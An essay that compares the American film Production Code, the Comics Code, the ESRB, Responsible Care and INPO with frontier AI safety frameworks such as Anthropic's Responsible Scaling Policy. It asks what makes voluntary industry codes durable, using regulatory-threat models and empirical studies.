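# What film, comics and video game codes suggest about the durability of voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks

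## Industry codes and frontier AI safety frameworks

Companies self-regulate when they write and apply rules for their own conduct, either to prevent government rules or to add to them. American film studios, comic book publishers and video game makers all did this in the twentieth century, usually while politicians were threatening to regulate them. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have similarly published policies on catastrophic risk.

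Scholars disagree about what counts as self-regulation. Some include any rule set by a non-governmental body, while others include only rules that a company both makes and enforces for itself. In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie borrow from Coglianese and Mendelson (2010), who define self-regulation as any system in which the target of regulation, whether a single firm or an association acting for several, "imposes commands and consequences upon itself". A company that publishes a rule but sets no consequence for breaking it meets only the first part of this definition.

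A rule still counts as self-regulation if a company adopted it under pressure, as happened with most of the rules discussed below. The pressure came from a regulatory threat, which is the chance, as companies see it, that government will impose rules if they do not act. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that American AI developers made their first voluntary safety commitments after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. This is the order of events one would expect if the hearings led to the commitments, though it does not prove that they did.

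Supporters of self-regulation usually argue that companies know their products better than any official does and obey rules more willingly when they wrote them, while critics object that companies profit from lax rules. Schuett and colleagues accept versions of both arguments. They assume that AI developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives do not match the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply.

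### Codes that forbid and ratings that label

An industry code is a set of rules that companies write for their own products and apply without a law requiring them to. Some codes forbid certain content, so a film producer who wants approval has to cut the offending scene. The approved film or comic then carries a seal of approval. Other codes only require a rating, which states the age group a product suits, so the producer can keep the scene and accept a stricter rating.

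A label can work much like a ban when gatekeepers act on it. Gatekeepers are businesses that products must pass through to reach customers, such as cinema chains, wholesalers and console makers. Cinemas, for example, might refuse every film with the strictest rating.

Three American codes supply most of the historical evidence. Hollywood's trade association, founded in 1922, adopted the Motion Picture Production Code in 1930, began to enforce it strictly in 1934, and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. Comic book publishers adopted the Comics Code in 1954, and the last publishers to use its seal gave it up in 2011. The video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, and the board still rates games.

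### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It resembles the codes that forbid more than it does a rating, since its main sanction is to hold a model back, but the prohibition is conditional. In outline the company does the following:

1. It names a capability that could lead to catastrophe, such as skill at designing weapons or at breaking into computer networks.
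2. It sets a capability threshold, a level of that ability which calls for stated safeguards or a halt.
3. It tests its models to see how near they are to the threshold.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, it applies the safeguards.
5. It decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or to go on training it.
6. It reports what it found and did.

The core of this is an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, explains that nobody knows in advance when a dangerous ability will appear, so a trigger spares companies from paying for safeguards too early while still obliging them to act in time. The Forum also notes that it is unsettled what the remaining risk in the fifth step should be measured against. A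 company that compares its model with a fixed point in the past has a steady standard, but may fall behind less careful rivals. If it asks only how much danger its model adds to what is already on the market, the accepted level of risk can gradually rise with each release.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out one such commitment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy's CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

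Anthropic required a full assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo it. That meant either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which expresses better performance as the extra training computation needed to produce it, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, because an attacker might steal the model or find a way around its refusals. They also had to forecast how much the results would rise with further training before the next round of tests.

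The most important detail is that Anthropic bore the burden of proof. It had to show that a model was well below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it.

Crossing the threshold required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic had to make its product robust against persistent attempts to extract help with weapons, and to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy, from theft. It expected the security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. The security requirement excluded attacks by foreign state programmes that specifically target the company, reasoning that further tests should confirm that a model at this level would add little to what such attackers can already do.

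The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", who was in charge of the policy, then made the decision and had to inform the board of directors before going ahead. If the safeguards were not ready, they could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without such measures, the company had to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic added that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

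The commitment became relevant in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold was wider. Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that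 a file as large as a model's weights would be hard to smuggle out.

Anthropic had begun preparing these safeguards before it knew whether it would need them, so in this case it did not have to choose between holding back a finished model and breaking its commitment.

The wording has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and a higher one for models that could substitute for the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at both thresholds. For the reporting step, it now publishes a general assessment every three to six months, such as its August *Risk Report* (2026).

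### The spread of the frameworks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

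By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve policies included safeguards on release and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy had none of these three.

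The frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary, since California, New York and the European Union have written parts of them into law. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, and Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause.

### Four questions to put to a code

Codes for horror comics and for AI models have little in common on the page. They become comparable when one asks who holds power over them:

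1. Who writes the code?
2. Who judges whether a company has complied?
3. What does a violator lose?
4. Who can change the code?

Anthropic, for example, writes its current safety policy alone, whereas film studios, comics publishers and game makers each worked through a shared body. This affects what defection (breaking or leaving a code while competitors keep to it) involves. A comics publisher that defected had to leave an arrangement it shared with its peers, but an AI company only has to revise its own document.

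Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. A full outside review of a risk report is compulsory only in narrow circumstances or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, asks for one. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described the February 2026 arrangements as a company "grading its own homework". At that time the trust could not require a review, so its new power partly answers their criticism.

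The policy is weakest on penalties. Anthropic commits to investigating reported breaches, correcting them and telling its board about the serious ones, but the policy gives no outsider the power to fine the company or keep its models from customers. A breach would mostly put its reputation at risk. Williams and Freund think the old promise to pause mattered for this reason, since breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. The policy therefore has many commands but few consequences, as Coglianese and Mendelson define those terms.

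The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, of July 2026, as the current one. It is the ninth version in less than three years, which is a fast pace for a document meant to bind its author, although many of the revisions were small.

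### Durable, captured and abandoned codes

A code is durable if companies keep obeying its central restrictions after the political pressure behind it has eased, even when they would benefit from breaking them. Age alone is not enough, because a rule that nobody has reason to break can last indefinitely without restraining anyone. No AI framework can pass this test yet, since the oldest turned three only in September 2026.

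A code is captured if the companies it is meant to restrain run it for their own benefit, or if some of them use it against others. It is reasonable to suspect capture when a rule mostly burdens small rivals and newcomers while the companies that wrote it carry on much as before.

Companies abandon a code when they withdraw its central restriction or stop applying it, even if they keep the code's name. A revision counts as abandonment only if a product that the old rule would have held back can now be released without an equally strict check. Companies that sign a code but never apply it have ignored it rather than abandoned it.

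These categories can overlap. A captured code may last for decades precisely because it suits the companies that run it.

A durable code is not necessarily a good one. The Production Code of 1930 forbade films to depict sexual relationships between Black and white people, and nobody benefited from the studios' long obedience to that rule. In AI, the greater worry is that a rule will stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking, in a field where the risks are poorly understood and changing fast. Williams and Freund would rather see a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it will not honour. Both points are fair, but a company can also make them when its only objection to a promise is the expense.

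Very little published work compares entertainment codes with AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum traces the frameworks to practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security, and does not mention film or games. Cusumano and colleagues study films and video games, along with broadcast advertising and airline reservation systems, but they draw their lessons for social media and other digital platforms. They conclude, from what they call a small and exploratory sample, that self-regulation may work best when accompanied by a credible threat of government regulation. Applying that conclusion to AI is a further inference, and it is weakened by how much harder AI models are for outsiders to check. Any parent could open a comic and see what was in it, but a model's ability to help with a weapon shows up only in specialised tests, most of which the company runs itself.

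## Economic models of self-regulation and the statistics that test them

The argument that self-regulation needs a threat behind it is based on cost. A code costs companies money, but a law usually costs them more. Companies that expect a law may therefore pay for a code if it makes the law less likely.

### The regulatory-threat model

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, adapted this argument from the theory of how established firms keep competitors out of a market. In their version, companies try to keep the public out of politics. Consumers would gain from stricter rules, but campaigning takes money and effort, so they do it only if the likely gain is worth it. Companies can deter them by restraining themselves until a law would add too little to justify a campaign. The companies have no reason to go further, so the code may well be weaker than the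 law would have been, but consumers still get part of what they wanted without campaigning.

Segerson and Miceli (1999) also studied legislative threats, specifically those behind voluntary environmental agreements. Cusumano and colleagues cite them for the point that a voluntary effort can depend on how strongly an outside threat reinforces it.

A stripped-down version of the model ignores the public's decision and looks only at the companies' costs. Let *c* be the cost of the code to each firm and *R* the cost of regulation to each firm. Let *p₀* be the probability of regulation without the code and *p₁* the probability with it. The industry gains from the code if

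*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *R*

The code has to cost each firm less than the cost of regulation multiplied by the fall in its probability. In an invented example, regulation would cost each firm 100, while the code costs each firm 20 and cuts the probability of regulation from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Situation | Cost of code | Probability of regulation | Expected cost of regulation | Total per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
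| No code | 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| Every firm keeps the code | 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 30 |
| One firm leaves: cost to that firm | 0 | 0.18 | 18 | 18 |
| One firm leaves: cost to each of the others | 20 | 0.18 | 18 | 38 |
| Weaker threat, no code | 0 | 0.25 | 25 | 25 |
| Weaker threat, every firm keeps the code | 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 30 |

With the strong threat, the code saves each firm 20. If politicians lose interest, the probability of regulation without a code might fall to 0.25. If the code still lowers it to 0.1, each firm pays 20 to avoid an expected cost of 15, so the whole industry does better without the code. In this example, the code stops being worthwhile once the probability of regulation without it drops below 0.3. The code could then end without any company cheating, because they could all agree to give it up.

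On this model, a code should not outlast the threat that produced it unless something else changes. The code might become cheaper to follow, for instance because companies have already paid for the staff and equipment, or it might acquire a new use. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, mentions a worry among some antitrust experts that leading firms use self-regulation to force out rivals with lower costs. A code captured in this way could survive for decades without any threat from politicians.

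The model also treats the cost of a code as fixed, which fits film cuts better than if-then commitments. A frontier safety framework may cost little while a company's models are below the threshold and a great deal once they cross it. In the example, the code lowers the expected cost of regulation by 40. A framework that costs 5 in an ordinary year is therefore worth keeping, but if crossing the threshold means a halt that costs 60, companies would save money by dropping the promise, even though the regulatory threat is as strong as before. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has measured the real costs well enough to show whether keeping such a promise would cost AI companies more than it saves them.

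A voluntary scheme can also be a sign that the threat of legislation is weak. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) models programmes in which government offers firms some technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these programmes as an inexpensive way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments turn to when political opposition rules out a tax. Industry codes are not government programmes, but the point partly applies to them, since officials' support for voluntary commitments does not show that they were able to pass a law.

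### Why each firm prefers that the others pay

In practice each company decides for itself whether to self-regulate, although the discussion so far has treated the industry as a single actor. If the industry avoids regulation, every company benefits, including those that did nothing to help. The economist Mancur Olson set out this free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose one firm in the example leaves the code, and its exit raises the probability of regulation only from 0.1 to 0.18. The firm saves 20 but its expected cost from regulation rises by 8, so it is 12 better off. It will leave unless leaving costs it at least 12 in some other way, perhaps through lost customers or a gatekeeper that refuses its products. The other firms' expected costs rise from 30 to 38 each, which is still less than 50, so they may put up with one defector.

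But every firm faces the same choice. If there are five firms and each exit adds 0.08 to the probability of regulation, every firm gains 12 by leaving, whatever the others do. Once all five have left, the probability is back at 0.5 and each firm's expected cost is 50, compared with 30 if they had all stayed.

Olson argued that large groups need sanctions to prevent this, while a small group may contain a member that values the shared benefit enough to pay more than its share. In the example, a firm would stay without any penalty if its own exit raised the probability of regulation by more than 0.2, because leaving would then cost it more than the 20 it saved. A company that the public identifies with the whole industry might be in this position, but a small one almost never is. A firm would also stay if a single exit would discredit the code altogether and return the probability to 0.5. Lenox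 cites a related result by Segerson and Dawson (2001), in which fear that a scheme will collapse keeps some firms in it, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation that would follow.

Ian Maitland (1985) described a problem that affects even managers who want to comply. According to Cusumano and colleagues' account of his argument, no firm can be sure that its competitors read their obligations as strictly as it does, so each does less than it would willingly do if it could count on the others. Anthropic has made a similar argument about competition in AI. This problem needs a different remedy from free riding. Maitland's managers mainly need reliable information about what their rivals are doing, whereas knowing that everyone else is complying gives a free rider more reason to leave.

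### Evidence that threats change behaviour

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation and found that an increased threat led firms to cut their releases. This supports the model, but membership also reflects environmental groups' ability to hurt companies directly through boycotts, lawsuits and protests, which Lenox lists as separate reasons to self-regulate. Firms may also have made some of these cuts without any pressure. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, notes a theory that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so firms save money by cleaning up.

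There is also some evidence from technologies closer to AI. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a summer research project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines six cases chosen from 20 leads after an hour or two of research on each. In several, the prospect of outside regulation seems to have encouraged self-governance. For example, the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on limits for recombinant DNA research largely wanted to avoid rules written by others.

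However, Loke finds no threat of regulation behind one of the two most successful cases, in which the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues persuaded other scientists in 1939 and 1940 to withhold nuclear research that might help Germany. The physicists feared the harm itself. If some AI developers do too, they could support a framework for a reason that the regulatory-threat model leaves out, although Szilard was asking scientists to delay publication, which is different from asking companies to forgo revenue. Loke also cautions that six cases, many of them from biotechnology, are too few to generalise from with confidence.

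### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme provides a much larger test, because detailed public data on pollution are available for the same period. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted the programme in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The worst event of those years was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' share prices also fell after the accident, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another.

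This shared reputation gave companies a reason to care about each other's conduct. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arose only in industries that people regarded as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified what procedures firms should have but left the results up to them. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a firm could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

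Enforcement was just as loose, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel persistent violators but had never done so.

King and Lenox studied which chemical companies joined Responsible Care and whether joining made them cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions by law, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

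King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Because big plants emit more than small ones, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

King and Lenox found that larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to belong, as Olson's theory predicts, since these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave these firms a form of insurance. Critics would find it harder to tell careless members from careful ones, and a member that had an accident could say it had followed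 accepted practice.

Membership did not make firms improve faster. On the measure that compares each firm with its own branch of the industry, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test, a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time and so removes any permanent differences between firms. In that test, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but the test has little power because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

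King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began, this time using each firm's total emissions. From 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among firms outside the programme but by only about 2 points among members. This difference did persist in the fixed-effects test. Like King and Lenox, we can therefore distinguish the fairly strong evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement from the weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

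There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. Firms chose whether to join, and a company that expected to have trouble cutting its emissions might have joined to deflect criticism, so slow improvement could explain membership rather than result from it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. All the models left most of the variation between firms unexplained. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so members were improving too. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may even have helped by drawing attention to the firms that stayed out. If those firms improved as a result, the programme would look worse in any comparison of members with non-members.

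The biggest limitation for a comparison with AI is that King and Lenox studied routine emissions, because accidents are so rare that they reveal little about any one firm. The Bhopal disaster helped bring about Responsible Care, but their results don't show whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely. This problem is worse for frontier safety frameworks, whose purpose is to prevent catastrophes. A company with a useless framework could go years without a disaster and so have the same record as a company with an excellent one.

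The finding about membership does carry over. A code can attract companies that want its reputation without following its rules if nobody checks compliance. Such a code also makes companies look alike from outside, an effect that King and Lenox compare to a smoke screen. An outsider who knew only which AI companies had published a safety policy could not have distinguished Cohere's, which set no capability thresholds, from the stricter ones.

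Responsible Care later changed, so the statistics above describe only its first years. In The Duke Chronicle's 2002 article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, a reply to Lenox's findings said that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal government report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. The reform depended on outsiders who could show that the original version was not working, which they could do because a law had forced every plant to publish its emissions. AI has no comparable public record of how close each company's models are to a dangerous capability.

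### Expulsion as a sanction

If weak enforcement attracts poor performers, strict enforcement should deter them. Lenox and Nash (2003) looked for this pattern in four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history of expelling members who did not comply.

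Lenox rightly presents expulsion as a speculative explanation, because the sample contains thousands of firms but only four programmes, which could differ in many other ways. The result also concerns which firms join, and does not show that expulsion makes those that stay behave better.

The theory behind it is sound, though, and expulsion matters more in the United States because the law limits other penalties. Fines imposed by a trade association can raise antitrust concerns, and companies may not jointly boycott a competitor that refuses to join. Lenox concludes that an association can do little more to a violator than remove it. In the worked example, a firm that leaves the code gains 12, so the threat of removal works only if membership is worth at least that much. Hollywood studios followed the Production Code only loosely until Catholic groups threatened boycotts in the 1930s, which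 suggests that compliance can depend heavily on outside penalties.

Nobody can expel an AI company from a framework it wrote for itself. The nearest equivalent to expulsion would be for customers, insurers or investors to refuse to deal with a company that lacks an adequate framework, but they would need to know what an adequate one looks like.

Loke describes a similar case among makers of synthetic DNA. Large pharmaceutical companies, which bought large amounts of it and worried about their own public image, pressed the manufacturers to screen orders and customers for danger. It helped that four manufacturers controlled 80 percent of the market. The US government later issued its own screening document, which Loke found weaker than either of the industry's private standards, so a government rule is not always stricter than the code before it.

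### Nuclear power and INPO

The usual example of a safety code that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up in 1979 after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Before then, the industry had never tried to draw up a common plan for safety problems in running its plants. INPO, which the industry pays for entirely, sets performance standards and helps operators learn from each other's experience.

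In his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care, as do Cusumano and colleagues.

There were far fewer nuclear companies than chemical companies, and they ran the same kind of business. They knew that the public would blame all of them for an accident at any one plant. In chemicals, a few large companies cared about the industry's image, while many small ones had little stake in it. Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear companies, so a careful operator had less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one.

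INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could inspect a plant and close it, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry faced two agencies, one for the environment and one for workplace safety, whose authority was divided and contested.

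In the model's terms, the commission kept the probability of further regulation high for the whole industry, and it could also heavily penalize a single company that defected. A general threat of legislation does only the first. This may be why public anger after Bhopal was enough to get Responsible Care written but not enough to make its members improve faster. It would also mean that a general threat to regulate AI does little to stop one company from weakening its own framework, unless some official can act against that company in particular.

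The evidence on INPO is less rigorous than the evidence on Responsible Care. Rees wrote a detailed case study but did not compare INPO's members with similar plants outside it, and nuclear safety might have improved after Three Mile Island even without INPO. The industry also had a small number of firms, a common business model, weak competition and a strong regulator, and it is impossible to tell from one industry which of these INPO needed.

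### Conditions for success and their application to AI

Cusumano and colleagues combine this research into a set of conditions. Self-regulation seems to work best when

- the companies are few, similar and dependent on one another;
- they see that they share a problem;
- they can monitor their own conduct and credibly control it; and
- outside pressure, whether economic, social or regulatory, makes compliance worthwhile where it is costly.

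King gives a similar account in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, but puts more weight on outsiders. King thinks effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and need clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. They also have a forum where members can discuss and change the rules. Such a forum could address the worry that AI rules will stay in place after the knowledge behind them is out of date.

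These conditions are plausible, but the film and video game cases do not test them independently. Cusumano and colleagues say in their article that they did not choose their industries at random, and that the ones they chose already fitted the literature's description of where self-regulation is likely to succeed. A proper test would also need industries that lacked the conditions.

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which favours self-regulation. Loke makes this point about the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence, as opposed to the much larger AI community. The companies also have similar businesses, and a disaster caused by one could hurt them all. But they compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, and the gains from getting ahead may be very large. By the reasoning in the worked example, self-regulation depends on whether a company that abandons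 its safeguards loses more than it saves, and having few companies does not guarantee that it will.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, apply the nuclear and aviation cases directly to AI. They draw four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important role in AI by using companies' expertise and resources. They chose industries in which company consortia had been key to improving safety, so their cases can show how such consortia succeed but not how often they fail. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators, whose backing INPO had from the start.

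## The film Production Code, 1922 to 1968

By the early 1920s, American film companies faced a serious threat of regulation and had a trade association to deal with it. They wrote their first rules in 1924 but did not strictly enforce any code until 1934. The threat alone was evidently not enough, so the changes of 1934 may help show what makes companies comply with a code.

### The threat of censorship

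Chicago gave its police the power to review films before release in 1907, and other cities and several states soon had censors. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1915, in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio*, after a film distributor objected to submitting every film to Ohio's censors and paying a fee for permission to show it. According to Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, the company devoted 51 of the 63 pages of its brief to free speech, but the justices unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Joseph McKenna conceded that films could convey ideas, but described showing them as "a business pure and simple" and thought them "capable of evil". Films had no constitutional protection as speech for the next 37 years.

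In 1921, legislators in 37 states introduced nearly a hundred film censorship bills. New York set up a censorship board that year, and seven states eventually had one. Maltby estimates in *The Production Code and the Hays Office* that places with official censors accounted for more than 60 percent of the studios' American sales and almost all of their foreign sales. Each board had its own standards, so a studio might have to cut the same film in several ways.

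The leading film companies founded the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, which became the Motion Picture Association of America in 1945. They founded it in 1922 and hired Will Hays, the Postmaster General and a Presbyterian elder, to run it. Hays won the association's first big victory without a code. In 1922, the association spent an estimated $150,000 to defeat a film censorship measure in a Massachusetts referendum. Voters rejected it by 563,173 to 208,252, and no major state passed a film censorship law after that. The regulatory-threat model leaves out the option of campaigning directly against a law.

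The studios worried about threats to their trade practices as well as censorship. The largest companies made films, distributed them and owned many of the cinemas that showed them. They also practised block booking, which required an independent cinema to take a whole package of films, some not yet made, to get the ones it wanted. Independent cinema owners wanted Congress to ban block booking, and the companies feared prosecution under the antitrust laws. Maltby argues that these trade practices mattered far more to the studios than censorship did.

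### Rules without penalties, 1924 to 1933

Hays's first rules, known as the Formula, covered which books and plays the studios could adapt. In 1927 a committee under Irving Thalberg, the production chief at MGM, listed 11 things that films should never show and 26 that needed special care. The committee took most of these items from cuts that state and foreign censors were already making. The association's Studio Relations Committee could only advise, and its best argument was that studios wasted money by filming scenes they would have to remove. Producers submitted 21 percent of their scripts for review in 1929, according to Piepenburg's *Not Yet Rated* (2018).

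Sound films gave the studios a reason to want firmer guidance. Local censors could easily cut a scene from a silent film, but a cut in an early sound film put the picture and soundtrack out of sync. Thalberg wanted a more permissive code, arguing that characters could now discuss delicate subjects. Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a film trade paper, wanted a code based on moral principles and recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to write it.

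The association adopted a compromise, the Production Code, in March 1930. Its first principle was that no film should "lower the moral standards of those who see it", and it set out a long list of restrictions on crime, sex, profanity and other subjects.

The companies made a separate, secret agreement on how to apply the Code. Studios could choose whether to submit scripts and were responsible for changing their own finished films. A studio that disagreed with the committee could appeal to a jury of production heads from the member companies. Quigley noticed that these terms let producers accept a Code they could later evade.

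Colonel Jason Joy, who ran the committee, had a small staff for some 500 films a year. The jury of studio executives that heard appeals was a bigger problem because, as Koppes points out, each juror knew that he might be the next to appeal and would then need the others' votes. Black (1991), in *Censorship*, says the jury almost always voted against the censors. An AI company that judges whether its own safeguards are good enough is even less independent than this jury, whose members at least competed with the studio they were judging.

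The Depression then made compliance more expensive. By Koppes's figures, weekly cinema attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933. Warner Brothers lost $14 million in 1932, and RKO and Paramount went bankrupt. Studios needed quick returns, and films about sex and gangsters provided them. When Hays complained in August 1932, the producer Joe Schenck replied that audiences had no interest in "namby-pamby subjects". He said that if the association insisted on the Code, producers would abandon it, even if that meant censorship in every state. In terms of the regulatory-threat model, Schenck was saying that complying with the Code now cost more than the regulation it was meant to prevent.

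Competition added to the pressure. In Thalberg's *Red-Headed Woman* (1932), a woman rises in society through a series of affairs and goes unpunished. Joy feared that rival studios would accuse the committee of favouring MGM and then try to outdo the film. Maitland described the same distrust between competitors.

The association's records support Maltby's argument that the Code influenced the studios before 1934, although many histories say they simply ignored it until then. In September 1931 the association required studios to submit scripts, and the Hollywood producers' organisation banned further gangster films. Howard Hughes had to rework *Scarface* four times before it passed in 1932. The Code also led to a 30 to 50 percent reduction in the cuts that official censors demanded. These years' reputation for wildness rests on about 25 films, roughly one percent of what the studios made.

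But partial enforcement caused its own problems. Joy observed that once the association had "practically denied" crime to the studios, they turned to sex as the next most reliable subject. By September 1932, 24 of the most prominent films among the 111 in production dealt with illicit sexual relations. Many of them technically complied with the Code by punishing or reforming the heroine in the last scene.

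*Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a federal study, explains the studios' conduct before 1934 more bluntly. It finds that the association restrained its members enough to defeat the censorship campaign of the early 1920s, and that the members then gradually disregarded their pledges. On this account, the aim was to do just enough to keep demands for censorship from returning, never to clean up films for moral reasons. Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts the same behaviour.

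### What changed in 1934

The association's board met in New York on 13 June 1934 and rewrote the rules for applying the Code, but did not change its moral principles. The table compares the new procedure with the earlier ones.

| | 1930 | 1931 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission of scripts | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Finished films | Studios make their own changes | Approval compulsory | Approval compulsory, with a certificate on every print |
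| Appeals | Jury of Hollywood production heads | Jury, then the association's board | The board only |
| Penalty | None | None | $25,000 fine, and no release by any member company |

The Studio Relations Committee became the Production Code Administration, with a larger staff. Joseph Breen, a Catholic and former press agent who had been doing most of the committee's work since August 1933, became its director. Breen wrote virulently antisemitic letters about Hollywood's producers to Catholic allies. He held the job for most of the next twenty years, and the film historian Thomas Doherty credits him with final say over more films than anyone else in the history of American cinema.

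Breen's formal power was narrow. Maltby explains that comments on scripts were only advice, and that Breen could reject only a finished film, by refusing it a certificate, or seal. By then the studio had spent its money, so producers had a strong reason to settle any dispute early.

Warner Brothers tested Breen's authority in the spring of 1934 with *Madame du Barry*, a comedy about the mistress of Louis XV. Breen rejected the script, but the studio's production chief, Hal Wallis, filmed it anyway. The board sided with Breen after a long discussion about the "danger to the investment of all the other companies". Breen also rejected the finished film. Jack Warner, who stood to lose everything the studio had spent on it, almost begged for help in recutting it. Black treats the dispute as the test case for control of Hollywood.

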